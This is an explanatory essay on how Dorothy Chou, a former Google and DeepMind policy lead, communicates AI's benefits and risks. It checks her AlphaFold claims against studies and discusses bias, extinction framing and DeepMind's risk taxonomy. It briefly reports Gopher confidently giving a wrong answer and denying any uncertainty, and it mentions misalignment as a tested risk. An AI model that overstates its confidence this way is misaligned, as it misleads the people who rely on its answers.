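# Dorothy Chou on communicating the risks and benefits of AI to the public

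## Dorothy Chou's work and her public statements on AI

Dorothy Chou specialises in technology policy and communications. She worked for about nine years at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Her field there was public engagement, which involves informing people outside a company about its technology and bringing their views into its decisions. She now advises the laboratory and chairs UCLPartners, an organisation that connects academic research with Britain's National Health Service. Since 2023 she has spoken and written about what AI is good for, how carefully companies should release it and how they might earn the public's trust.

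People who describe AI to the public can err in two ways. Hype framing overstates what AI can do or how soon its benefits will arrive, while doom framing describes AI mainly through catastrophes such as human extinction or machines taking control. A speaker can do both at once, since warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful. Chou spoke about AI for years on behalf of a company that builds it, so her views on this problem are worth reading, but with some care.

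### The Transparency Report

Chou spent seven years at Google in public policy and communications. Most of her later biographies single out her work there on the Transparency Report, Google's regular publication of figures on how often governments ask it to hand over user data or remove material.

In April 2010 Google (2010) announced a "Government Requests tool" with figures for the second half of 2009. The tool showed how many requests of each kind had come from each country and how many removal requests Google had turned down, but not how often Google handed over user data. David Drummond, the chief legal officer, wrote in the announcement that the company could not yet give that detail in a useful way. He argued for publishing the figures because more transparency would, in his view, lead to less censorship.

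By September 2010 the tool had grown into the Transparency Report, with a third category of data on traffic to Google's services that let anyone see when a country had blocked one of them. *Google Transparency Report launched* (2010), a blog post from that month, highlighted the British figures for January to June: 1,343 requests for user data, and 48 removal requests covering 232 items. Google complied fully or partly with 62.5% of the removal requests. The next year, Braithwaite (2011), in *Updated and more detailed Transparency Report*, announced the first percentages for user data requests that Google had met in whole or in part. This was a real step because the percentages showed how Google responded to the requests, as well as how many it received.

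In 2012 Chou, by then a senior policy analyst, was writing the announcements herself. In *More transparency into government requests*, Chou (2012) reported that Spanish regulators had asked Google to remove 270 search results linking to blogs and newspaper articles about individuals and public figures, including mayors and prosecutors. A Polish public institution had asked for the removal of links to a site that criticised it. Google refused both requests. Over the same six months, it complied with an average of 65% of court orders and 47% of less formal requests. Chou called it alarming that demands to remove political speech kept coming, some from Western democracies, and added that the numbers showed only a small part of what happens on the web.

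A second post, Chou (2012), in *Transparency Report*, explains the timetable. When Google published the first figures, it did not know what later ones would look like, so it pledged to release them twice a year, which meant it couldn't quietly skip a bad half-year.

Speaking at the University of Pennsylvania about three years after the launch, Chou explained the reasoning behind the project. Diamond recounts in *Internet Censorship, Surveillance, and Corporate Transparency* that she compared the internet to a new social contract in which people give up certain freedoms to companies each time they click "Agree", so companies owe them an account, much as governments do. But nobody elected the companies, and she thought courts should decide what is legal. She also argued that the project served Google's long-term interest in keeping its users' trust. She acknowledged a weakness in the data,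 calling the report a "numerator without a denominator", presumably because Google could count only the requests it received. At the same event, Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian law professor, said that Brazil's proposed internet rights law could not have won such broad support without the report's figures.

Chou was one of several people who made Google's Transparency Report, and she later explained the work to the public. UCLPartners' *Dorothy Chou*, a short biography, credits her with creating the industry's first Transparency Report, as does HRDAG, a human rights data organisation whose advisory board she joined in April 2026. Both say nearly 90 companies now follow the standard. New America, a think tank where she was a fellow, wrote during her time at Dropbox that she "helped launch and develop" the report. The record better supports New America's wording. Wired traced the idea to notes that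 an engineer, Amanda Walker, made at a Google privacy meeting in the summer of 2009. Drummond signed the launch announcement, and Braithwaite wrote from a team called Transparency Engineering.

The achievement is substantial, but it applies only partly to AI. Apart from the compliance rates, the report exposed what governments did. Disclosing a company's own failings is harder, and an AI company attempts this harder kind of disclosure when it tells the public about the dangers of its own models. Google's record there is weaker. Nearly a decade after that privacy meeting, Wired listed among the company's troubles a data exposure that the Wall Street Journal revealed, which affected more than 500,000 users of Google's social network, Google+.

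### Dropbox, Uber and DeepMind

After Google, Chou led corporate communications at the file storage company Dropbox, then worked at Uber on policy for consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars. According to HRDAG, she started a campaign at Uber with civil rights leaders that helped more than 7,000 people with low-level offences on their records find work as drivers.

Chou also seems to regret how Uber dealt with the transport industry. In Tech'ed Up's *AI Deep Dive*, a 2023 podcast interview, she called the company "incredibly disruptive" and wondered whether it could have talked with the industry more as a partner. The host, Niki Christoff, who had worked with her at Google and Uber, joked about throwing cease and desist letters in the trash, and Chou agreed. She applied the lesson to AI, saying that a company that expects to disrupt an industry should be talking to that industry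 about how to adopt the technology.

Sources disagree about her titles at DeepMind. According to Foresight Institute's podcast page, *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust*, she has run the company's Public Engagement Lab for nine years, which would mean the lab dates from about 2017. But in 2023 Tech'ed Up introduced her as Head of Public Affairs. Slush's conference biography, *Dorothy Chou*, lists her as "Head of Policy", and South Summit's programme for a June 2026 talk, *Dorothy Chou*, lists her as "Director of Policy & Public Engagement". The nine years probably cover her whole time at the company, during which her role changed, with the lab as its most recent name. None of these organisations gives dates for the changes.

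"Public engagement" suggests listening to citizens, and SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou* describes her work at the lab as envisioning what futures with AI could look like. But in 2023 she was in Washington to talk to policymakers and was also dealing with European regulators, so part of her job was what most people would call lobbying.

Chou, formerly Google DeepMind's Director of Public Engagement, is now a strategic adviser to the company, according to UCLPartners, which says she advises senior leaders on research ethics and responsible innovation. She holds a master's degree in practical ethics from Oxford. According to HRDAG, she has stakes in more than 40 young companies and in seven venture capital funds.

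### What she has said, and where

Her public record on AI is small. These are the main texts:

- The Tech'ed Up interview of 2023, which covers the release of AI systems, public consultation, biased data and regulation.
- An article in the Guardian from August 2023.
- A panel in Stockholm in 2024, which Billion Dollar Moves published as a podcast with a transcript. The audience was family offices, firms that invest the money of wealthy families, and Sandro Gianella of OpenAI sat beside her.
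- Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, an essay she wrote with her colleague Zoë Brammer, from late 2025 or after. They argue that philanthropy and government should bear the early risk of scientific ventures so that private investors can follow.
- Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science*, an undated written Q and A with Tom Kalil on the same theme, including the distance between an AI prediction and a result that a laboratory has confirmed.
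- Existential Hope's *How tech can earn public trust*, a podcast episode announced in July 2026. Its subjects include science funding and the risk that AI companies will repeat a mistake the biotech industry made with the public.

The words "hype" and "doom" come mostly from the people around Chou. She uses neither as a label in the Tech'ed Up interview, the essay or the Q and A. The South Summit organisers titled her 2026 talk "Beyond the Hype: Why Science Is the Smarter Bet for AI". An earlier CogX Festival session, *Ted Chiang*, listed her with the science fiction writer under the heading "Beyond techno-utopias and techno-dystopias", a similar pair of ideas. A programme title is weak evidence of what a speaker thinks, so any view she holds on hype or doom has to be inferred from how she answers when someone else raises them.

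In a 2023 conversation, Christoff half-joked that computers would take over, take everyone's jobs and keep people as pets on leashes. Chou laughed but did not say how likely she thought a takeover was. Instead, she said that a technology this powerful deserves exceptional care and that companies should test AI systems with many kinds of people before releasing them to everyone. Over the rest of the conversation, she named more immediate dangers: false statements that people take as fact, data that leaves out whole communities, and systems that entrench the power of those who already have it. She said one of her biggest fears was that lawmakers would write rules around current systems and that those rules would be obsolete by the time they took effect.

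On the Stockholm panel, the moderator remarked on how recent the hype felt and asked where AI stood. Chou said chatbots and image generators were one angle, but she found the scientific uses more meaningful, and she went through protein structures, harmful genetic mutations and weather forecasts. She asked the investors whether they wanted to throw money at another general-purpose model or "a sentence on a computer screen". Shifting attention to science works against hype about chatbots, but it does nothing to stop a speaker from overstating the science. When the moderator later asked about extinction, Gianella took the question.

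So in both cases Chou moves to a more concrete topic than the one she was asked about. This is sensible communication, and it probably leaves an audience better informed about the systems they will actually encounter. But a listener who wanted to know whether DeepMind's own staff fear a catastrophe would not have found out from the 2023 interview.

### Translation in both directions

Chou's view of her own profession connects these texts to her earlier work. She described the profession to Christoff as a two-way street. On a good day, she said, people in policy and public affairs translate the public interest to the company, and they also work with policymakers and the public on how the technology could serve them in a way that earns and keeps their trust.

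Companies neglect inward communication, which conveys the public's reactions to the people building the technology. Christoff gave an example from their time at Google, which then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A television programme showed an engineer kicking a robot dog. The engineers were proud that the robot could regain its balance, but viewers saw a man kicking a dog, and somebody had to explain that to the engineers. Chou's example was her mother, a scientist, who had tried ChatGPT the night before and complained that it gave no citations and answered differently in Chinese. Chou thought these were the right questions and pointed out that nobody had told the public to ask them.

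Chou also thinks companies should listen to governments. She said technology companies have tended to treat them as unimportant, even though elected officials are "literally your biggest user signal". She wanted a "public mandate" for AI, meaning that the public consents to the technology rather than companies imposing it.

Her thinking had shifted since the Transparency Report. In Pennsylvania she wanted Google to be a neutral intermediary that left hard decisions to the courts. By 2023 she held that scientists and companies could no longer simply innovate and leave the moral responsibility to government. She traced this division of labour, rather loosely, to the philosopher John Rawls. She reasoned that the scientists who build an advanced system are among the few people who can forecast its effects, so they must help decide what happens to it.

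### Speaking for the company

DeepMind paid Chou to represent it, and her advice often suited the company. She said in 2023 that companies should not test unfinished AI on the public, at a time when ChatGPT, a competitor's product, was dominating the news. That may well be a good rule. But a year later, when the moderator in Stockholm reminded her that she had thought OpenAI released too soon, she said that OpenAI could take risks that a laboratory inside a company like Google could not, and that organisations make different trade-offs at different stages of life. By that explanation, DeepMind's caution came at least partly from its ownership and not only from principle, so a reader who had heard only the 2023 rule would give DeepMind too much credit.

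Her interviewers did not press her very hard either. Christoff introduced Chou as a good friend and remarked that Google tries hard to do the right thing, and Chou agreed at once. Both admitted to being "a little biased" about the value of public affairs. Chou had known Gianella for about 20 years. Renaissance Philanthropy, which published both the essay and the Q and A, was DeepMind's partner in the $30 million funding programme that those texts promote. Chou also invests in science herself while urging other investors to do so. In Stockholm she mentioned her latest stake, in carbon capture.

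However, Chou worked with the people making decisions at DeepMind and knew which arguments persuaded them, while an outside critic can judge a company only by what it releases. Her remarks are most credible when they criticize her own side, as when she told Christoff that companies are sometimes too slow to care about the public interest, or that the technology industry has not worked out how to do public participation well. When her advice also serves DeepMind's interests, her word isn't enough, and the evidence has to come from what the company did and from people it did not pay.

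## Describing a benefit: the example of AlphaFold

Chou's main example of what AI is good for is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. She explained it to a lay audience in the 2023 interview with Tech'ed Up. In later texts, she spent more time on the work that remains after a prediction.

### From DNA to disease

Chou started with DNA, which every listener has heard of. She said DNA expresses itself in proteins, the building blocks of life. A protein's shape affects what it does, and she gave the example of the Covid virus's spike protein, which most people remembered from news about vaccines. Misfolded proteins can do great damage, and she named Alzheimer's and Parkinson's as diseases connected with them. So knowing the shapes of proteins should help researchers understand diseases and, "hopefully", build compounds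 to treat them.

This is a good explanation because it needs no chemistry and each step gives the listener a reason to care about the next. The science is only a little more complicated. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and DNA specifies their order. The chain then folds by itself. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, compared this in Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025) to a flat-pack bookshelf that assembles itself when someone opens the box.

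Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but working out the final shape is very hard. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) repeats a classic estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids could fold into about 10⁴⁷ shapes. Trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

Since 1994, researchers have compared prediction methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and assessors score how closely each prediction matches the experimental result. A prediction that scores 90 is considered as accurate as an experiment. Up to 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures that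 scientists have contributed to since the early 1970s. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other, so these patterns indicate which parts of the chain lie close together.

Some of Chou's examples imply that AlphaFold can do more than it does. Researchers determined the structure of the Covid spike protein by experiment, as Hill and Stein note, and vaccine designers worked from that structure. Chou didn't claim otherwise, but a listener could easily conclude that AlphaFold helped to make the vaccines. The link to Alzheimer's is also indirect. AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein normally settles into, not how it misfolds, and according to ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), it tends to predict one dominant shape for a protein that has several. In *AlphaFold*, DeepMind's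 five-year review, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) link misfolding to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in the same way, so this is probably the company's standard explanation.

Chou mentioned plastic-eating enzymes only briefly. Christoff, the host, said that such an enzyme could deal with the microplastics in the ocean, and Chou agreed. AlphaFold can help by showing engineers which parts of an enzyme matter and where they might change it. They would still have to make the enzyme, show that it works in seawater and find a safe way to use it there. Chou let Christoff's claim stand, but a speaker who wants to avoid hype also has to correct a friendly host's exaggerations.

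### 200 million structures

Chou mainly compared the time involved. She said that determining one protein structure used to take four to five years of a PhD and a lot of expensive machinery, and that DeepMind had now released 200 million structures at once. At that rate, 200 million structures would take 800 million to a billion years of doctoral work.

The starting figure is high. Jumper says a structure takes a year or more of a PhD student's time and perhaps $100,000, while Hill and Stein give a range of months to years. At one year each, the total falls to 200 million years, which is still enormous. But nobody would have done all this work, because many of the proteins are close relatives, and a biologist who knows one already knows a good deal about the others. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, describe how researchers sorted 214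 million predictions by similarity and, after discarding fragments, had 2.3 million groups of at least two structures.

Chou also counted predictions and experimental results as if they were the same thing. Scientists have determined about 130,000 different protein structures by experiment, which covers less than 0.1% of known proteins. There are roughly 1,600 times as many predicted structures.

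The predictions also vary in quality. Nature (2022) reported that EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the database with DeepMind, assessed about 35% of them as highly accurate, meaning as good as an experimental structure, and another 45% as good enough for many uses. Researchers should not rely on the remaining 20% or so, some 43 million predictions, in the same way.

Users can tell which ones these are, because AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. Varadi and colleagues explain how to read it:

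| Score | What a researcher can do with that part of the structure |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | Study fine details, such as the site where a drug might bind |
| 70 to 90 | Trust the general path of the chain |
| 50 to 70 | Use it with caution |
| Below 50 | Treat it as a part that probably has no fixed shape |

A low score is often useful because it can indicate that a stretch of protein is floppy. But drug designers usually need scores in the top band, so well under 200 million structures are ready for their work.

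The release also didn't cover "all structures", as Chou said it did. The database left out very long proteins and all viral proteins, including her own example, the Covid spike. In November 2022 its maintainers had to correct about 4% of the predictions, which a numerical bug had made inaccurate.

A smaller number might work better for a lay audience. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review article, reports that AlphaFold raised the share of human protein material with a known or predicted structure from 48% to 76%. The number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29. These figures are about the listener's own body, and they show that the work is unfinished.

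### What changed in the laboratories

What scientists did with DeepMind's predictions matters more than how many it released. The broadest study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Google DeepMind supported the work, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, states that it kept full control of the method and the report.

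The study compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate, and their proteins tended to be less similar to known proteins. They published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers and laboratories themselves had no significant increase in clinical citations.

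Hill and Stein instead counted the structures that the whole field deposited in the Protein Data Bank, and found that the rate had hardly changed since AlphaFold's predictions came out in July 2021. If AlphaFold users produce 45% more structures, the total should arguably have risen. One likely explanation is that the most productive scientists were the first to adopt AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite earlier research that found this. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists by their earlier careers to reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. AlphaFold itself may therefore account for only part of its users' 45% higher output.

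Experimenters did use AlphaFold, even though the total stayed flat. They often start with a similar known structure as a template and adjust it to fit their data, and an AlphaFold prediction can now serve as that template. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a short summary of Hill and Stein's paper, reports that by the end of the period experimenters used a prediction for more than half of the new structures that had no close experimental relative.

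The strongest evidence of a benefit is a change in which proteins scientists choose to study. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that had none. After the release, basic research on the second group grew by 16% to 25% relative to the first, and by more than 35% by 2024. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 appeared. Scientists had neglected many proteins partly because they couldn't see their structures, and they are now studying more of them.

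Medicine has changed less. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug experiments on proteins whose structures had newly become available, although their data are noisy and miss much of what drug companies do in private. Hassabis and colleagues write that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims to understand disease. Using the medical subject headings attached to papers, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put the share at 9.4% for papers that cite AlphaFold directly and 14.8% for those further along the citation chain. The share in structural biology generally was around 24%.

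Jumper thinks AlphaFold may have made structural biology as a whole 5% or 10% faster, which he considers extraordinary for a field of that size. His estimate is much less dramatic than hundreds of millions of years, and it is closer to what a working scientist would notice.

### The disease Chou did not name

In 2023, Chou said that staff at the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit that develops medicines for illnesses with little commercial market, had told her that one of DeepMind's structures could have a huge impact on a disease. She did not name the disease, but said it affects "two x" the number of people who had died from Covid. BBC News' *DeepMind uses AI to tackle neglected deadly diseases* lists the targets of DeepMind's partnership with DNDi as Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, both caused by parasites.

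By early 2023 governments had reported nearly 7 million Covid deaths to the World Health Organization, so the disease would need to affect almost 14 million people. The WHO estimated that 6 to 7 million people were infected with Chagas disease, about half that number. It estimates that leishmaniasis causes 700,000 to 1 million new cases a year. Neither disease fits, but Tech Newsday gave a figure of up to 23 million for the two together, so Chou may have combined them or remembered an older estimate.

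The comparison would mislead even with the right numbers, because it compares the number of people who have one disease with the number who died of another. A listener will probably think the unnamed disease is deadlier than Covid. Google DeepMind made a similar mistake in the headline *The race to cure a billion people from a deadly parasitic disease* (2022). The disease is leishmaniasis, which a billion people are at risk of catching. The severe form, which is fatal without treatment, has 50,000 to 90,000 new cases a year.

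Google DeepMind's article is better than its headline. DNDi had a promising molecule that killed the parasite, but its chemists didn't know how it worked and could not improve it. Michael Barrett, a biochemist at the University of Glasgow, traced the molecule's effect to one enzyme. The enzyme sits in a cell membrane, which makes its structure extremely hard to determine by experiment. AlphaFold predicted the structure, and Barrett's group worked out by computer how the molecule fits into the enzyme. The chemists could then choose which changes to make to the molecule instead of guessing. The article says plainly that the molecule has a long way to go before it becomes a treatment, "if it ever gets there".

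DNDi's *Nobel prize for chemistry awarded to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper* (2024) confirms that its teams used AlphaFold to speed up drug discovery for both diseases. Patients have benefited from DNDi's other work. The NTD NGO Network's *DNDi* reports that the organisation has delivered 13 new treatments for six diseases since 2003. In July 2026, DNDi announced that the WHO had recommended new, safer treatment regimens for leishmaniasis. AlphaFold is unlikely to have contributed to these treatments, because Jumper puts the usual timeline for a drug at seven years or more and the chemists were still redesigning their molecule in 2022.

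Chou has since said that she is proudest of the DNDi work, according to the notes to her Existential Hope episode. Her pride is deserved, because AlphaFold got a stalled project moving for patients whom the market neglects. The example is strong enough without a comparison to Covid.

### "Only on a screen"

Chou gave a more careful account later, in a Q and A that Renaissance Philanthropy published. Tom Kalil asked her what it takes to get from a promising prediction to a verified result. She answered that a prediction "exists only on a screen". Turning it into something a doctor can use requires laboratories, materials and experiments that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. She called this a reality gap, which is also known as the validation gap.

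Chou wants experimental scientists to join a project before the prediction exists, so that someone is ready to test it. She also criticised her own industry, saying that parts of it reward people for staying in simulation, where demonstrations look clean. Chou proposed a shared database of negative results, so that scientists could learn from others' failed experiments what not to try. She mentioned none of this in the 2023 interview, where she said little more than "hopefully" about the steps between protein structures and drugs.

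Hill and Stein describe a case in which scientists turned an AlphaFold prediction into a discovery. The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a little-known sperm protein called Tmem81, which led her team to suspect that it joins two other proteins to form a complex that recognises the egg. They confirmed this with further experiments and published the result in 2024.

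The validation gap may also give investors good reasons to put less money into biotech. On the Existential Hope podcast in 2026, Chou asked why investment in biotech kept falling after DeepMind's Nobel Prize, and said this was not "rational or logical". Jumper puts the cost of a structure at about $100,000 and the cost of a drug at about $1 billion, so a free structure saves roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost of a drug. AlphaFold 2 doesn't remove the expensive and uncertain steps that come later.

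Her remedy is what she and Brammer call blended finance in their Renaissance Philanthropy essay. Public and philanthropic money would go in before private investment and pay for open data as well as research. Funders could tie some payments to practical milestones or promise to buy a product if it succeeds.

The proposal addresses the right part of the problem, since few private investors will pay for tests whose results everyone can use. A reader commented under the essay that AlphaFold also shows the proposal's weakness, because the public paid for the data while much of the financial gain goes to a private company. Chou and Brammer ask for permissive licences on publicly funded work, but these wouldn't give the public a share of the profits.

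### Can other fields repeat it?

Kalil suggested to Chou that AlphaFold might be too good an example, because people could see it as a "once-in-a-generation stroke of luck", given that scientists had been filling the Protein Data Bank since 1971. She replied that it succeeded because of three conditions that other fields can create: a well-defined problem with a clear measure of success, which CASP supplied; plenty of open data; and researchers who were comfortable with long time horizons and didn't care about the boundaries between disciplines. She was most hopeful about genomics, climate modelling, materials discovery and parts of neuroscience, where much of the data exists but nobody has brought it together.

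The reply is persuasive up to a point. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reach a similar conclusion, that AI can help make progress on a bottleneck when the problem is clear and the data already exist. But the data can be very expensive. Jumper counts about 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, and at $100,000 each they would cost about $20 billion to produce. A field that only needs to gather scattered records could move quickly, but one that has to run the experiments first might wait decades.

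Chou's answer also leaves part of the objection unanswered. It explains how science could get more systems like AlphaFold, but most people know AI as a chatbot. AlphaFold 2 does one narrow task, and its predictions come with confidence estimates and can be checked against experiments. Its success is a poor reason to trust a chatbot's medical advice, and a speaker who presents it simply as what "AI" can do encourages people to make that mistake. It is better to name the system and say what it does.

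A statement for a lay audience could do this and still be short:

> "AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most tasks in our cells. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take a year or more. AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million. About a third of those predictions are as accurate as an experiment, nearly half are accurate enough for many uses, and researchers should treat the rest with caution. Scientists are now studying proteins they used to neglect, and some are using the predictions to look for new drugs. As of late 2025, none of those drugs had reached the market. Predicting a protein's shape is an early step in developing a drug, and researchers still have to find a molecule that works and show that it is safe in people."

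## Describing risks and deciding when to publish them

Chou describes the risks of AI much as she describes AlphaFold, by starting with something the listener already knows. Most of her examples are harms that have already happened or faults that any chatbot user can quickly find.

### The dangers she names

One of her examples is biased sentencing algorithms. Courts use sentencing software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Software trained on biased records can carry that bias over to new defendants.

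Chou gave a less familiar example on Tech'ed Up. The founder of the Obsidian Collection, a Chicago organisation, grew up in a predominantly black community. She asked her son to search Google for an incident from her childhood, and he found no trace of it. Outsiders had written the accounts of the community's events that did appear, so she began digitising black archives and helping communities label their own data. Chou complained more broadly that companies release technology that works for most people and is "good enough" for everyone else, and that "everyone else" is always the same group.

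DeepMind's own research supports her. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, a large language model, and several smaller versions of it on two sets of tweets, one in African American English and one in white-aligned English. Every version was worse at predicting the tweets in African American English. Larger models did better on both sets, but at about the same rate, so the gap remained. Chou proposes filling holes in the data and training systems on "contrasting" sources. Her remedy is aimed at the right problem, although she gave no evidence that it works.

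Another danger is that people believe false answers. Chou's mother had complained that ChatGPT gave no citations, and DeepMind had seen a worse version of this fault in Gopher. When asked who won the women's US Open in 2021, Gopher answered Naomi Osaka. The winner was Emma Raducanu, but DeepMind had assembled the training text by November 2020, ten months before the final, so the text could not have included the result. When asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers, Gopher answered no.

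In her Q and A with Renaissance Philanthropy, Chou applied the same worry to science. When AI agents help to plan research, an invented fact at the start can affect an experiment's design, a laboratory's spending and perhaps a decision about a patient. This is her most valuable warning because it concerns the scientific uses of AI that she recommends.

Her vaguest warning is that AI could either entrench or disrupt existing power dynamics, and could do so quickly because it doesn't require laying new pipes, as the internet did. She did not say whose power she meant, though Google would be an obvious candidate.

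Chou does not discuss human extinction or the loss of human control over AI in either text. She comes closest when she says she wants AI to be "harmless, if possible".

### One sentence about extinction

DeepMind's leaders have been much blunter than Chou. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Lila Ibrahim, then its chief operating officer, both signed it. Chou probably gave her interview a few months earlier, so she wasn't avoiding the statement. Still, the public would have got a very different idea of DeepMind's worries from her than from Hassabis.

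There is a good case for her emphasis, because present harms have identifiable victims and governments can write rules against them now. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing damage. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to them, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Other critics add that such stories benefit technology companies by drawing attention away from the products those companies already sell.

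The case for talking about extinction is that people stand to lose so much that even a small chance would deserve a lot of attention. Some experts don't think the chance is small. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20% within three decades. Such estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check. But Chou argues that the scientists who build advanced systems are among the few people who can forecast their effects. If so, the public should hear what those scientists fear, even when it sounds like science fiction.

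Ibrahim, now the company's chief AI readiness officer, shows how to do this briefly. When Royle asked her for the odds of extinction, she answered, "It's not zero", and said that anything more exact would be a guess. She was just as sceptical of Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036. She thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk of extinction. Her answer is better than saying nothing, and it is hardly doom framing, since she also said that she focuses on how AI can solve practical problems such as extreme weather and industrial waste.

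### Do extinction stories distract people?

The usual argument for not discussing the risk of extinction from AI is that people have limited attention, so they will forget about bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

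Participants in three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

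The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase may be due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

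In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with distraction. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, which show no consistent sign of distraction but don't prove that it never happens.

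The experiments also can't measure how years of coverage affect a government's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation. Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, but a minister with one AI bill to write has to choose what goes into it.

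Newer studies examine whether talk of extinction persuades people or moves them to act. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed less among people who already knew the subject. The event clearly changed minds, though an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical and a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

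Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more doubtful. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, and the messages that worry people most may not inform them best.

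The studies support Chou's habit of using concrete examples, but they give her little reason to leave out extinction. A speaker could begin with harms that are already happening, then add that some people building AI think it could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how likely this is.

### The paper that waited

In Chou's main example of handling risk well, an internal review committee delayed a paper on a language model until it could appear with a risk taxonomy, an ordered list of the kinds of harm the technology could cause. She does not name the paper.

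It was very probably the Gopher paper. On 8 December 2021, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher together with a taxonomy of risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind had Gopher's training text by November 2020 and published the paper 13 months later, which leaves time for a delay. But the announcement mentions neither a committee nor a delay, so the match is an inference. The taxonomy can't explain the whole wait, because Weidinger and her co-authors finished it in the summer of 2021, and testing Gopher on 152 tasks must also have taken time.

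The taxonomy has 21 risks in six areas:

| Area | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Stereotypes, hateful language, worse performance for some groups |
| Information hazards | 3 | Leaking private data, or inferring it correctly |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Disinformation, personalised scams, code for cyberattacks |
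| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Users trusting a system too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Energy use, worse jobs, benefits that reach only some people |

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate each risk with an invented conversation and label the risk "observed" or "anticipated". More speakers should use these labels, because a single word lets listeners distinguish problems that have already occurred from ones that might.

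Chou's list closely resembles this taxonomy. Bias belongs in the first area, unsupported answers in the third and entrenched power roughly in the sixth. Both leave out superintelligence and any risk that depends on abilities several years away. That was a reasonable limit for a study of language models in 2021, and its authors expected others to update the taxonomy.

DeepMind has since widened its list of risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A speaker who relied on the 2021 taxonomy would leave out dangers that DeepMind now tests for.

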